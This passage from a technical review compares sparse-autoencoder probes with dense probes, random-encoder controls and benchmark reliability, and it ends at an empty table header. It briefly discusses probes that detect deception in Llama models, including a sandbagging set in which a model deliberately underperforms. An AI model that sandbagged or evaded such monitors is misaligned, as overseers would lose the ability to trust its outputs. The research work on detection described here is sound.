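### The "living room" latent

Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight kinds of shift. Two datasets were harder versions of tasks on grammar and on whether a passage answers a question. Three tasks involved detecting a particular phrase in a sentence, such as "living room" or "social security", and the test sentences were in a different language. The other three were about historical figures, and the test sets changed how names were written or used cartoon characters instead. Each shifted test set had 300 examples.

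The researchers could not use validation data from the original source to tell which method would transfer best, so they compared logistic regression on raw activations with one fixed SAE probe. Logistic regression did better overall. With 300 examples, the standard error of an AUC can be about 0.03, so small differences on individual datasets mean little. The researchers chose an SAE with an L0 of 114, lower than in the main experiments, because it came with descriptions of its latents. Probes generally did better at higher L0, so this choice may have slightly hurt the SAE probe's results.

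The "living room" task shows that a latent can seem well suited to a task and still fail when the language changes. The top-ranked latent had a description that mentioned living rooms and parlors. Its AUC was 0.99 on English test sentences but 0.64 after the sentences were translated into French. To find out why, the researchers translated the phrase "living room" into 15 languages. The latent was most active on the English phrase and inactive on the French one.

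The researchers examined the eight latents with the largest mean differences. The table shows five of them, with English scores from the validation data.

| Description of the latent | AUC in English | AUC in French |
|---|---|---|
| Living rooms or parlors | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Technical terms and components | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Indoor spaces and times of day | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Parts of a house, such as the basement | 0.75 | 0.62 |
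| Laboratory equipment and materials | 0.73 | 0.65 |

None of the eight latents had an AUC above 0.65 in French, so no choice among them would have made a good one-latent probe. Scores in English also predicted scores in French poorly. The latent for technical terms was second best in English but worse than guessing in French, and the latent for laboratory equipment was the best in French, though it had no obvious connection to the task. The researchers suggest that this latent's description may be wrong or that the French test set contains an accidental cue of its own.

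Accidental cues in the training data were probably not the main problem. Removing latents whose descriptions looked irrelevant improved performance on two of three tasks, but the gains were much smaller than the losses from the shift. The "living room" latent was relevant to the task but did not work in French.

English labels could not have revealed whether a latent would transfer to other languages, because a latent for the English phrase and a latent for the same idea in any language could have identical values on every training sentence. If the dictionary contained both, the ranking would have scored them equally. If it contained only the English one, no ranking rule could have found one that transfers.

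### Tests that favored latents

Anthropic's experiments on bioweapons prompts also tested translation, with the opposite result. Bricken and colleagues converted one of their synthetic test sets into other languages, such as Korean and Hebrew, and into encodings such as base64. On the converted set, the SAE probe had an AUC of 0.96 and the probe on raw activations had 0.90, a larger gap than on the original set. In one example, rewriting a harmless question about recovering from pneumonia in texting shorthand changed the raw-activation probe's classification but not the SAE probe's.

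This is the clearest published case of latents transferring better across languages, though the work was preliminary. The task also differed from finding a single phrase. A classifier for biological threats can draw on many latents, so it may still work in other languages even if some of those latents respond only to English. The latents had no advantage on the prompts written by people.

Outside language models, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that SAE latents gave higher accuracy than the original embeddings on image datasets that differed from the training data. The study suggests that training the SAE on ImageNet, a large image collection, made ImageNet's classes easier to learn.

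Goodfire, an interpretability company, built a detector for the Japanese technology firm Rakuten and reported on it in *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025). The detector checks messages to Rakuten's AI agent for personal data, such as names and addresses. To protect users' privacy, Goodfire trained it only on synthetic messages, then tested it on real ones in English and Japanese. The probes used a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B and an SAE with 32,768 latents.

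The SAE probes found more of the personal data in real messages than any probe on raw activations, including attention probes. They did as well as DeBERTa, a smaller language model that Goodfire had finetuned for the task, when a detection had to have exactly the right boundaries, but worse when flagging half of an item was enough.

The result surprised Goodfire, which offers several possible reasons. The shift from synthetic to real messages may have been larger than in earlier studies. The SAE was only eight times as wide as the activation, which may have kept concepts from splitting across many narrow latents. The probes also classified individual tokens instead of whole prompts, and much of the data was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 does not officially support. On English data from the training distribution, the SAE probes had no advantage.

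The choice of classifier may also matter. The SAE probe used a random forest, and the main probe on raw activations used XGBoost. Both combine decision trees, which suit latents better than raw coordinates. Goodfire also tried logistic regression and reports the classifier that worked best for each input, which makes the comparison fairer. But the test messages are private, so outside researchers can't easily check the result or try a stronger baseline.

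In all three cases, the SAE's training data was closely related to the task: biology text for Anthropic, ImageNet for the vision models, and a mixture of English and Japanese for Goodfire. This similarity could account for an important part of the advantage, and it fits the improvement Smith and colleagues got from chat data. None of the three used a short list of latents ranked by mean difference as its main method, so they are better evidence for the value of the dictionary than for the value of the selection step.

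### Good latents that the ranking misses

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) reported more mixed results on whether a model can tell that a question is answerable. The researchers used Gemma 2 and 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages, only some of which contain the answer. They searched 131,000 latents for the best one-latent probes, then tested those probes on four other datasets: similar questions from another source, yes-or-no questions, equations with known or unknown variables, and questions about the ages of real celebrities and invented people.

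On SQuAD, the best latents had an accuracy of about 0.8 and dense probes about 0.9. On the other datasets, neither was reliable. A few of the top latents matched the dense probe on the similar questions, and some did well on celebrities, where the dense probe did badly. The latents did poorly on yes-or-no questions. Dense probes trained on different samples of SQuAD varied widely on the other datasets, so one training run is weak evidence of how well a dense probe transfers.

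When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they found a latent with an accuracy above 80% every time. Someone with labels only from SQuAD would not know which latent to use on each new dataset, so it would be misleading to credit the SAE with the best one. In one of the two layers studied, the SQuAD search had not found the good latents for yes-or-no questions, equations and celebrities. Heindrich and colleagues conclude that the standard search can fail even when good latents exist.

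These latents may not all represent answerability, though. A latent that activates on famous names would do well on the celebrity questions but be useless for equations. Combining up to five latents chosen with the same labels improved accuracy on SQuAD, but did not beat the best single latent on new datasets.

### Would a perfect dictionary help?

Researchers also disagree about what to conclude about SAEs from these tests. In an exchange on X about the DeepMind study, Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued that sparse probes might not transfer much better than dense ones even if an SAE split activations perfectly into understandable latents, with nothing missing. In his view, the study tested whether classifiers transfer better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. That hypothesis could be false however good the SAE is, in which case the result would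 count against using interpretability for this task rather than against SAEs in particular.

Neel Nanda, who co-wrote both the DeepMind study and the one by Kantamneni and colleagues, replied that the size of the gap still counts against SAEs. He would have been satisfied if SAE probes had come close to dense ones. He took the large gap as a sign that the SAE had not found the right concepts, either because the model has no real concept of harmful intent or because the SAE failed to learn it. He said he had also lowered his opinion of SAEs because of other failed applications and known defects such as absorption.

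Marks has a good point about sparse probes. Suppose a perfect dictionary has separate latents for fraud, violence, poisoning and 50 other kinds of harm. A probe on 20 latents would cover the kinds most common in the training data and miss others in the shifted data. A dense probe might find a direction that all the kinds share. It would then do better because the sparse probe is limited to 20 latents, not because the dictionary is defective. Smith and colleagues write that they are no longer sure that even an optimal SAE should beat a dense probe on shifted data.

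The result on reconstructions is harder to explain this way. Those probes were dense, and they would have lost nothing with a complete dictionary, which would have reproduced the activations exactly. Their loss is evidence of a defect in the SAE, but we can't tell from it how much of the sparse probes' gap came from the same defect.

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from known features, which let them test a perfect dictionary directly. They trained probes to detect one feature that appeared only in certain combinations with others, then tested the probes on new combinations. With the true dictionary and an algorithm that works out the active features separately for each input, a probe reached an accuracy of about 0.97 on the new combinations, even with 10,000 features. Probes on SAE latents had no consistent advantage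 over probes on raw activations. Using the same algorithm with the SAE's dictionary did not help much, so the SAE's learned directions seem to have been the main problem.

A perfect dictionary can therefore help a lot when the label corresponds to one of its features. This is the most favorable case, and harmful intent may not correspond to a single feature. The probes also had access to all the features, so the experiment doesn't show that a probe limited to a few of them would transfer well.

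In *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, Marks recommends judging interpretability by practical tasks. He considers it a fairer test to let people use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a probe may use. In *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, he argues that interpretability is unlikely to improve a classifier when the training data resembles the test data, but might help when all the available training data contains a spurious cue. Labels alone can't then separate the cue from the concept, but a person who knows what the latents represent might be able to.

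Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tested a similar idea with principal components instead of SAE latents. They trained deception probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on role-playing scenarios and tested them on other kinds of deception. Probes limited to the components with the largest probe weights on the training data transferred no better than probes on the full activation. They then had a language model describe each of the first 100 components from examples and rate how likely the component was to transfer. They kept the 19 components with the highest ratings.

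Using descriptions to choose components raised AUC from 0.706 to 0.881 on reports about insider trading, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Choosing components with labels from the test domain reached 0.929 and 0.832, so the descriptions closed 78% of the gap on insider trading and 25% on sandbagging. The experiment used one model and one training dataset, but it shows that a small set of components can transfer well even when the training labels give no good way to find it.

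## Keeping the ranking and replacing the dictionary

To measure what the dictionary contributes to an SAE probe, researchers replace the SAE latents with units that were not trained to represent concepts, and keep the text, labels, ranking rule, k and final classifier the same. Any accuracy that remains does not depend on a learned dictionary.

A convenient summary is the share of above-chance accuracy that the control retains:

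R = (A_control − c) / (A_SAE − c)

Here A is accuracy and c is the accuracy of guessing. If the SAE probe is right 90% of the time, the control 80% and guessing 50%, R is 75%. R can make a control look better than it is, because the control in this example makes twice as many errors as the SAE probe. R also doesn't measure how much of the accuracy comes from the dictionary and how much from the labels. Both probes use the activations of a trained language model, and much of the accuracy they share comes from those activations.

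### Why random directions work at all

Gurnee and colleagues noticed before the first SAE probes that even randomly chosen neurons hold substantial information about a task. Random directions in activation space should too. For a dense probe, the choice of directions makes no difference. If Q is a random rotation, then

w·x = (Qw)·(Qx)

so a probe on the rotated activations can reproduce any probe on the original ones. A probe limited to one unit can't combine directions in this way, and it works only if some unit happens to point roughly the right way.

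In a large dictionary, one usually will. Suppose the activations vary equally in d dimensions, and two classes differ along one direction enough for a dense probe to reach 99% accuracy. A probe on a single unit then has an accuracy of about Φ(2.33c), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and c is now the cosine similarity between the unit's direction and the one that separates the classes. With 2,304 dimensions, the best of 73,728 random directions has a cosine of about 0.09, which gives an accuracy of 58%. But a language model's activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If nearly all the variation were in 100 dimensions, the best cosine would be about 0.40 and the accuracy 82%.

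Because this kind of partial alignment carries over to new examples, held-out data can't reveal that the unit is random.

### SAEBench's probing test

Most of these controls use the sparse-probing test from Karvonen and colleagues' SAEBench, which researchers rely on to compare SAEs. The test follows the usual procedure, mean-pooling the latents and using one, two or five per probe, and reports accuracy on held-out texts. The tasks cover professions, product reviews and their sentiment, natural languages, programming languages and news topics. Karvonen and colleagues intended high accuracy with so few latents as a sign that the SAE gives each concept a few latents of its own.

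The probing test uses only the encoder, since the latents' values do not depend on the decoder after training. Chanin (2026) confirmed this in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* by shuffling the decoder directions of a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B, so that each latent was paired with another latent's direction. The SAE's score on a test of editing facts in the model fell from 0.697 to 0.290, but its probing accuracy with five latents barely changed, from 0.858 to 0.857. A control for sparse probing therefore has to change the encoder.

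### SAEs with frozen parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests three SAEs in which some parts stay random while the rest train as usual:

- The frozen-decoder SAE keeps its decoder directions at their random starting values. Its encoder is free to learn.
- The soft-frozen SAE lets each decoder direction move, but only while its cosine similarity to the starting direction is at least 0.8. Its encoder is also free to learn.
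- The frozen-encoder SAE keeps its encoder directions random. It learns only the thresholds at which latents become active, and the decoder.

The researchers trained these and ordinary SAEs on the same 500 million tokens of web text, with the same settings and starting values. In the main experiments, all the SAEs use activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and have 73,728 latents, 32 times the number of coordinates in an activation. Most of the comparisons use JumpReLU SAEs and BatchTopK SAEs. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that limits the total number of active latents across a batch of tokens instead of the number for each token.

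The paper's main sparse-probing result is an accuracy of 0.69 for the controls and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. The 0.69 comes from an SAE with a frozen decoder and an encoder trained on 500 million tokens. The researchers drew the decoder directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, which gave 0.692, while drawing them uniformly gave 0.669. The result shows that an SAE can produce a good single latent without learning its decoder directions, but not that a random encoder would do as well.

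The frozen-encoder SAE is the relevant control. In one comparison, with an L0 of 225 and one latent per probe, it reached an accuracy of 0.65 and the fully trained SAE reached 0.70. Guessing gives 0.50, so

R = (0.65 − 0.50) / (0.70 − 0.50) = 75%

This estimate is rough because it comes from a single training run of each SAE. If the scores were each off by 0.01, in opposite directions, R could be anywhere from 67% to 84%.

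The same paper reports averages over three seeds at an L0 of 160, for two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B. The table uses the frozen encoder with uniformly random directions.

| Model, layer and SAE type | Trained, k = 1 | Frozen encoder, k = 1 | R | Trained, k = 5 | Frozen encoder, k = 5 | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 12, BatchTopK | 0.721 | 0.638 | 62% | 0.849 | 0.731 | 66% |
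| Gemma, 12, JumpReLU | 0.704 | 0.635 | 66% | 0.843 | 0.747 | 72% |
| Gemma, 19, BatchTopK | 0.806 | 0.722 | 73% | 0.900 | 0.812 | 78% |
| Gemma, 19, JumpReLU | 0.813 | 0.701 | 64% | 0.900 | 0.795 | 74% |
| Llama, 16, BatchTopK | 0.766 | 0.713 | 80% | 0.874 | 0.798 | 80% |
| Llama, 16, JumpReLU | 0.798 | 0.682 | 61% | 0.882 | 0.766 | 70% |

A random encoder thus retains 61% to 80% of the above-chance accuracy. That is a lot for untrained directions, and a good reason not to treat a high probing score as proof that an SAE has found the model's concepts.

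With five latents (k = 5), the trained SAEs are 8 to 12 percentage points more accurate than the frozen-encoder SAEs. At layer 19 of Gemma, the trained SAEs are wrong on 10% of the examples and the frozen-encoder SAEs on 19% to 21%. The paper reports smaller gaps of 3% to 8% because it compares the trained SAEs with the best control, which always had a trainable encoder.

### Is the gap larger than the noise?

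Chanin also measured how much SAEBench scores change when nothing about the SAE does. The audit ran each test five times with different random seeds on an SAE with about 65,000 latents, trained on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. With one latent, probing accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.009 between runs. To be 95% confident that two single-run scores really differ, the gap has to exceed

2.78 × √2 × 0.009 ≈ 0.035

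where 2.78 comes from the t-distribution and allows for having only five runs.

The headline gap of 0.03 falls just below this threshold, but the comparison is approximate. Noise varies between SAEs, and a smaller SAE on the same layer had a standard deviation of 0.004, which gives a threshold of about 0.016. The headline scores are also averages over three seeds, and by Chanin's formula averaging three runs would lower the original threshold to about 0.020. However, the fully trained SAE's three scores had a standard deviation of 0.026, much more than rerunning the test would produce, so something besides the test must have varied. Using this larger spread, the gap is about 1.7 standard errors, and the researchers did not find it statistically significant.

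The result for the frozen encoder is much clearer and shows that trained encoders add something that random ones lack. The gap of 0.083 in the same setting is more than twice the single-run threshold and about five standard errors. The difference at k = 1 is significant in five of the six comparisons in the table. Accuracy is less noisy with five latents (k = 5), where the single-run threshold is 0.012 and the smallest gap in the table is 0.076.

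### How random is the soft-frozen SAE?

A language model could describe the soft-frozen SAE's latents almost as well as those of a trained SAE, with an average score of 0.88 compared with 0.90, and the soft-frozen SAE did slightly better at editing facts. The researchers argue that its directions are too close to random to represent real features. They calculate a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ that a given feature direction lies within the permitted distance of any starting direction.

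This calculation does not rule out partial alignment. Let u be a latent's starting direction and f the direction of a feature at right angles to it, both of length 1. The direction

v = 0.8u + 0.6f

has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with u, so training may reach it, and 0.6 with f. By comparison, the best of 73,728 purely random directions has a cosine of only about 0.09 with f. The soft-frozen SAE therefore has plenty of room to learn, and its results say little about what a random dictionary can do.

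The frozen-encoder SAE, which can't adjust the directions that activate its latents, was much harder to interpret. Only about 30% of its latents had a description score above 0.7.

The soft-frozen SAE's extra freedom did not reliably improve probing, even when it improved reconstruction. At layer 12, the soft-frozen SAE explained 79% of the variance in the activations, compared with 57% for the BatchTopK frozen-decoder SAE. But its probing accuracy with five latents was 0.723, lower than the frozen-decoder SAE's 0.797 and about the same as the frozen encoder's 0.731.

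### A control without any training

The frozen-encoder SAE takes about 12 hours to train on one GPU, mostly to fit a decoder that probing never uses. Chanin ran a simpler control on an SAE with 16,384 latents, replacing the encoder with random directions that share one threshold. Chanin chose the threshold on 20,000 tokens so that L0 matched the original's (124.5 compared with 124.7). With five latents per probe on three of the usual datasets, accuracy was 0.744 for the random encoder and 0.858 for the original, so R is 68%.

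This result is close to the table above, although the SAE, datasets and treatment of thresholds differ. Learned thresholds seem to matter little. Anyone building an SAE probe could run this control on their own task in the time it takes to encode the texts again. Repeating it with several random encoders would help, since a single draw may be lucky.

The two papers describe similar results differently. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* emphasizes how much accuracy remains. Chanin says sparse probing passed this check because the random encoder scored well below the original, but warns that its score of 0.744 could easily be mistaken for that of a weak but meaningful SAE.

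### A dictionary from the model's own weights

*The Signs Were Always There* uses a dictionary that needs no SAE training but, unlike random directions, reflects what the language model has learned. It starts from the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and keeps only the sign of each entry. For each token, the method finds others with similar sign patterns and splits them into groups. The neighbors of "France", for instance, separate into names for Paris and names of other countries. Each group becomes a unit, defined by the coordinates on which its members agree in sign. The unit's value on a new activation is the share of those coordinates that have the expected sign.

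The researchers merged the groups into 16,000 units and compared them with a 16,384-latent SAE for Gemma 3-4B. They ranked the units in both dictionaries by class contrast on the same training texts. With one unit per probe, accuracy was 0.837 for the sign dictionary and 0.891 for the SAE. With five units it was 0.921 and 0.940, and with 50 the two performed equally well. The paper reports that the sign dictionary retained 92% to 100% of the SAE's above-chance accuracy. These percentages are not directly comparable with the 61% to 80% for frozen encoders, because the 92% for one unit implies a chance level of roughly 0.2. With a chance level of 0.5, the same accuracies would give 86%.

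The SAE's advantage depended on the task. On professions, the two dictionaries performed almost identically at every k. The largest difference was in recognizing languages with one or two units, where the SAE was almost perfect from k = 2. Each unit of the sign dictionary is a group of related words, so no single unit represents "French text" as a whole, and a probe has to add up several.

Preprocessing accounted for a good part of the difference. The method subtracts an average activation from each text's activations before taking signs. On two of the datasets, the sign dictionary trailed by 0.059 at k = 1 when this average came from isolated tokens, by 0.018 when it came from running text, and by 0.014 when it came from Wikipedia, which shared no text with the datasets. A much wider SAE (262,144 latents) did not do significantly better than the sign dictionary on the same two datasets at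 any k.

The method works less well early in the model. At layer 5, the sign dictionary trailed the SAE by up to 0.07, probably because the unembedding matrix describes the model's output and has less in common with its first layers. At layer 19, the sign dictionary matched the SAE even with one unit.

The sign dictionary is therefore evidence that useful units for probing can come from sources other than SAE training. It doesn't show that any set of units would work, because the unembedding matrix was also trained on a huge amount of text. The researchers also repeated a related search for units, covering 175 concepts, in language models with random weights. They found none of the concepts in two models and 11 in a third, compared with nearly all of them in the trained versions.

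Heap and colleagues randomized the language model's weights instead of replacing the dictionary. According to *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, their 2025 study found that SAEs trained on these random transformers still produce features. Such a model has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the tokens in the text, so a latent can respond consistently to a word or a group of words. A readable latent may therefore describe the input without showing that the model uses the concept. This matters less for probing, because the aim is to classify the input.

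### Coarse and specific concepts in clinical trials

How much a learned dictionary helps may depend on the label. *SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) used an SAE for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 65,536 latents to predict from a clinical trial's registered plan whether the trial would be completed. It compared the SAE with a random dictionary of the same size and with the activation's 4,096 raw coordinates, with negative coordinates set to zero. On each token, it kept only the 24 largest values for the SAE and the random dictionary, and the two largest for the raw coordinates.

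On 1,000 test trials, the probes had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 64.8% with SAE latents, 62.9% with random directions and 56.9% with raw coordinates. The difference between SAE latents and random directions was 1.8 points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 4.9. The probe using random directions retained about 87% of the SAE probe's above-chance accuracy, though neither probe was very accurate.

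The SAE probe could choose only from latents that a language model had been able to name, that concerned clinical content, and that were common enough to use, which left about 1,500 candidates. The random dictionary had about 38,000, which gave more chances both to find a predictive direction and to overfit.

When predicting the number of participants, the random dictionary needed more units to match the SAE. With 107 units each, the SAE probe was off by 363 participants on average and the random probe by 379. With 408 directions, the random probe's average error fell to 361. The probe on raw coordinates was off by 383, no better than always predicting the median.

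The SAE had a much clearer advantage on specific concepts. Experts annotated 1,000 trials with 167 attributes of their entry criteria, such as pregnancy, allergy or alcohol abuse. For each attribute, Shen used half of the trials to choose the single best unit from each dictionary and tested those two units on the other half. This is the selection step with k = 1, and here the SAE could use all of its latents.

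| Units | Average F1 | Attributes with F1 above 0.5 | Attributes with F1 above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 0.399 | 58 | 28 |
| Random directions | 0.221 | 19 | 4 |
| Raw coordinates | 0.137 | 5 | 0 |

The units in each row were chosen using the same labels, and the SAE and the random dictionary had the same number of units to choose from, so neither the labels nor the size of the search can explain the difference between the two dictionaries. Whether a trial gets completed depends on many weak cues, and a probe can add these up from almost any set of directions. Pregnancy is a narrower concept, and a single random direction is unlikely to match it.

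Shen also had a language model name the units in each completion probe, then checked whether another language model could use the names to identify the right passages. This worked for 46% of the SAE latents, 25% of the raw coordinates and 20% of the random directions. In a harder version that included passages with weak responses, the figures were 25%, 7% and 4%. But only the SAE latents had passed a round of naming and testing before the probe could use them. Although the later test used new passages, this selection probably exaggerates the difference.

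### Do better dictionaries score higher?

The controls measure how much accuracy remains without a learned dictionary. Chanin's audit also asked whether learning a better dictionary raises the score. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so the audit turned to *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark that Chanin had helped create. It generates artificial activations by adding up known features:

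a = Σ cᵢdᵢ + b

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, cᵢ is its strength, which is usually zero, and b is a constant. The standard version represents 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About two-thirds of the features form hierarchies in which a specific feature can be active only if a more general one is, as with "golden retriever" and "dog". Some features also tend to occur together, and some are much more common than others.

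The audit used 35 SAEs, covering five types at seven L0 levels each. Each SAE had 4,096 latents, too few to represent most of the features. Chanin assumed the SAEs would learn roughly the 4,096 most common features and treated the others as outside the SAE. The audit measured quality by pairing each decoder direction with a different true feature and averaging the cosine similarities of the pairs. It then built 92 probing tasks, each of which involved detecting whether a certain feature or combination of features was active.

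The table shows the rank correlation between an SAE's probing accuracy and its quality. A value of 1 means that better SAEs always had higher probing accuracy.

| What the probe detects | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature inside the SAE | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| A combination of features inside | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| A combination of features inside and outside | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
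| One feature outside | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| A combination of features outside | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.22 |

Probing scores rise with dictionary quality when the task involves features the SAE could have learned, but not when it involves only features the SAE could not have learned. This is the best evidence that sparse probing measures something about what an SAE has learned, because a benefit from dictionary size alone would be the same for all 35 SAEs.

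Several details weaken this evidence. The correlations are lower when quality is measured by how well each latent detects its closest feature. For single features inside the SAE, the correlation with this measure was 0.31 at k = 1 and −0.22 at k = 16. Chanin counted a test as successful if it tracked either measure of quality, which is a lenient standard. The test also stops distinguishing good SAEs from mediocre ones once the task is easy. At k = 16, almost every trained SAE detected single features with more than 99% accuracy, although their quality scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

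The result for features outside the SAE also depended on the artificial data. Chanin repeated the experiment on three variants of the data, using smaller sets of SAEs. The correlation for single outside features stayed low, at 0.13, when features were half as common, but rose to 0.73 when they were 1.5 times as common and to 0.67 when their strengths varied more. According to Chanin, a probe can detect an outside feature through latents for features that occur with it, once the outside feature is common enough. The low correlations in the table are therefore not a general property of sparse probing.

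### Reconciling the two papers

A test can track quality and still give random dictionaries high scores. For example, if four trained SAEs, from worst to best, have accuracies of 0.66, 0.68, 0.70 and 0.72, the correlation between accuracy and quality is perfect. But if a random encoder has an accuracy of 0.65, it achieves 68% of the best SAE's margin over guessing, so most of that margin is available without training. The correlation doesn't reflect the random encoder's accuracy, which the controls measure.

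The negative control in Chanin's audit fits this explanation. Better SAEs did not score higher on features outside the dictionary, but they may still have scored better than guessing. Any direction, whether or not an SAE learned it, can help detect a feature it partly overlaps with.

The audit's correlations also apply only to trained SAEs. The quality measure depends only on the decoder, which sparse probing never uses. Probing results and the quality measure are related because the encoder and decoder are trained together, and shuffling the SAE's decoder removes that connection.

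Experiments on real language models provide some further evidence that the dictionary matters. Chanin trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and tested them at regular intervals, and their sparse-probing scores improved with training. If probing depended only on the number of latents, the scores would not have improved. Sparse probing was much worse at comparing similar SAEs. In another experiment, Chanin trained four variants of one design with three seeds each, and when probes used one latent, a different variant scored highest for each seed.

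A version of the test based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets was more reliable, with a threshold of 0.004 instead of 0.035 for comparing single runs at k = 1. The frozen-encoder comparison could measure the dictionary's contribution much more precisely if it used these datasets.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* frames its findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves, and suggests that there is better evidence of real learning when a design clearly outperforms the frozen controls. The SAEs in that paper already meet this standard when judged by sparse probing with a frozen encoder, especially at k = 5.

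### How much the dictionary misses

Artificial data can also show how far a learned dictionary is from a perfect one. In *SynthSAEBench*, every feature has its own direction, which is the situation SAEs were designed for. In the comparison described earlier, the best type of SAE still detected the features less accurately than a dense probe, so a learned dictionary can be incomplete even when a correct one exists.

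*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a much worse result on its own artificial data, which had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. The SAEs had 3,200 latents, enough for every feature. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four SAE types recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although these SAEs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%.

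The two results differ partly because they cover different features. The comparison on *SynthSAEBench* covered only the most common quarter of the features, while the recovery rates cover all 3,200. The rarest of these were active in about one in 300,000 activations, and the SAEs recovered almost only the most common ones. The features were also packed more tightly in the 100-dimensional data, which makes them harder to separate.

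When the researchers tried their SAEs on *SynthSAEBench*, a BatchTopK SAE with 20 active latents had an average similarity of 0.32 to the true features, well below the 0.56 to 0.79 in Chanin's audit. Here too, the averages may cover different features. Chanin averaged only over matched pairs, whereas the other average may include all 16,384 features, many of which the SAE had no room to learn.

The advantage of a learned dictionary should therefore be greatest for concepts that were common in the SAE's training text. The SAE may have no latent for a rare concept, and the top-ranked latent may then be little better than the best random direction. None of the frozen-encoder experiments compared common concepts with rare ones, so this remains untested on real language models.

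## Keeping the dictionary and changing how latents are chosen

Replacing the dictionary shows how much accuracy remains without learned latents. Another control keeps the dictionary and changes how researchers choose latents from it. They can draw latents at random, pick them by written descriptions of what they respond to, rank them with labels, or give the probe all of them. If ranking with labels does much better than drawing at random, much of the probe's accuracy depends on the choice. If the two do about equally well, most of the latents are useful for the task and ranking adds little.

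### Random neurons and random latents

When Gurnee and colleagues compared ranking rules on neurons, they also fitted probes on randomly chosen neurons. The table compares the F1 scores of these probes with the mean-difference scores given earlier.

| Neurons chosen by | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.663 | 0.712 | 0.755 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.890 |
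| Gap | 0.259 | 0.228 | 0.204 | 0.168 | 0.135 |

The advantage of choosing neurons by rank rather than at random falls by almost half when the probe uses eight neurons instead of one. Each additional random neuron adds some new information, while the next neuron in the ranking often repeats information from the earlier ones. If the probes used every neuron in the layer, the gap would be zero because both would have the same inputs.

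An F1 of 0.573 is much better than guessing on these tasks. A classifier that labels every example positive has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of positives. For most of the tasks p was between 11% and 26%, so this baseline averages about one third. One random neuron beats the baseline by about half as much as the top-ranked neuron does, and eight random neurons beat it by about three quarters as much as the top eight do.

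The scores in the random row are probably too high, though, which makes the labels look less useful than they were. All the experiments started by cutting the neurons to 1,024 by mean difference, so the random draws may have come from a list that the labels had already shortened. The reported score is also the one from the best layer, so there were up to 32 chances for a random draw to include a good neuron.

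Random SAE latents do much worse. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* is mainly about a single direction that accounts for up to 99.9% of the variance in some models' activations, but it also includes a probing test. The tasks were to recognize sentiment in film and product reviews, the topic of a news story, and the emotion in a short text. Each probe used values averaged over the first 64 tokens, and the labeled selection ranked latents by mutual information. These are the average accuracies over eight language models.

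| Input to the probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20 random active latents | 47.0% |
| 1 latent chosen with labels | 58.6% |
| 20 latents chosen with labels | 78.2% |
| 100 latents chosen with labels | 81.9% |
| Full activation (dense probe) | 84.3% |

In all eight models, a single latent chosen with labels beat 20 random ones. Choosing the 20 latents with labels closed about 84% of the gap between the random latents and the dense probe. The random latents did only slightly better than a probe given just the activation's position along the dominant direction, a nearly useless input that yielded 39% accuracy.

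Random latents probably perform so badly because they are sparse. The SAEs allow 64 active latents per token, and the widest have 16,384 latents. If activity were spread evenly and independently, a given latent in the widest SAEs would be zero on every token in about 78% of the 64-token texts. A random neuron, by contrast, nearly always has a nonzero value for the probe to use. Labeled selection may therefore help partly by finding latents that are active on this kind of text at all. Researchers could do that without labels by discarding latents that are rarely active.

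### Latents chosen by their descriptions

Public libraries of SAEs often include a short description of each latent, which a language model writes from texts on which the latent is active. Someone who wants to detect French could search the descriptions for "French text" and use the matching latent without labeling any passages.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works on two layers each of the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. Each concept was the description of one of the SAE's own latents, so the dictionary supposedly had a latent for every concept. This setup favors choosing latents by description, since a concept from another source may have no matching latent.

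For each concept, the language model GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that express it. The Gemma model under study wrote another 72, without any mention of the concept, as negatives. The test set had about 72 examples per concept and included harder negatives, in which a related word appears in a different sense. For a concept about rivers, such a text might mention a bank that lends money.

The researchers compared two ways of choosing one latent. The first takes the latent whose description supplied the concept. The second takes the latent with the highest AUC on the 144 training examples, regardless of its description. Both use the latent's own value as the score, so neither fits a probe afterwards. The dense methods were a linear probe and difference-in-means, whose direction is the average activation on positive examples minus the average on negative examples. The table gives test AUC.

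| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
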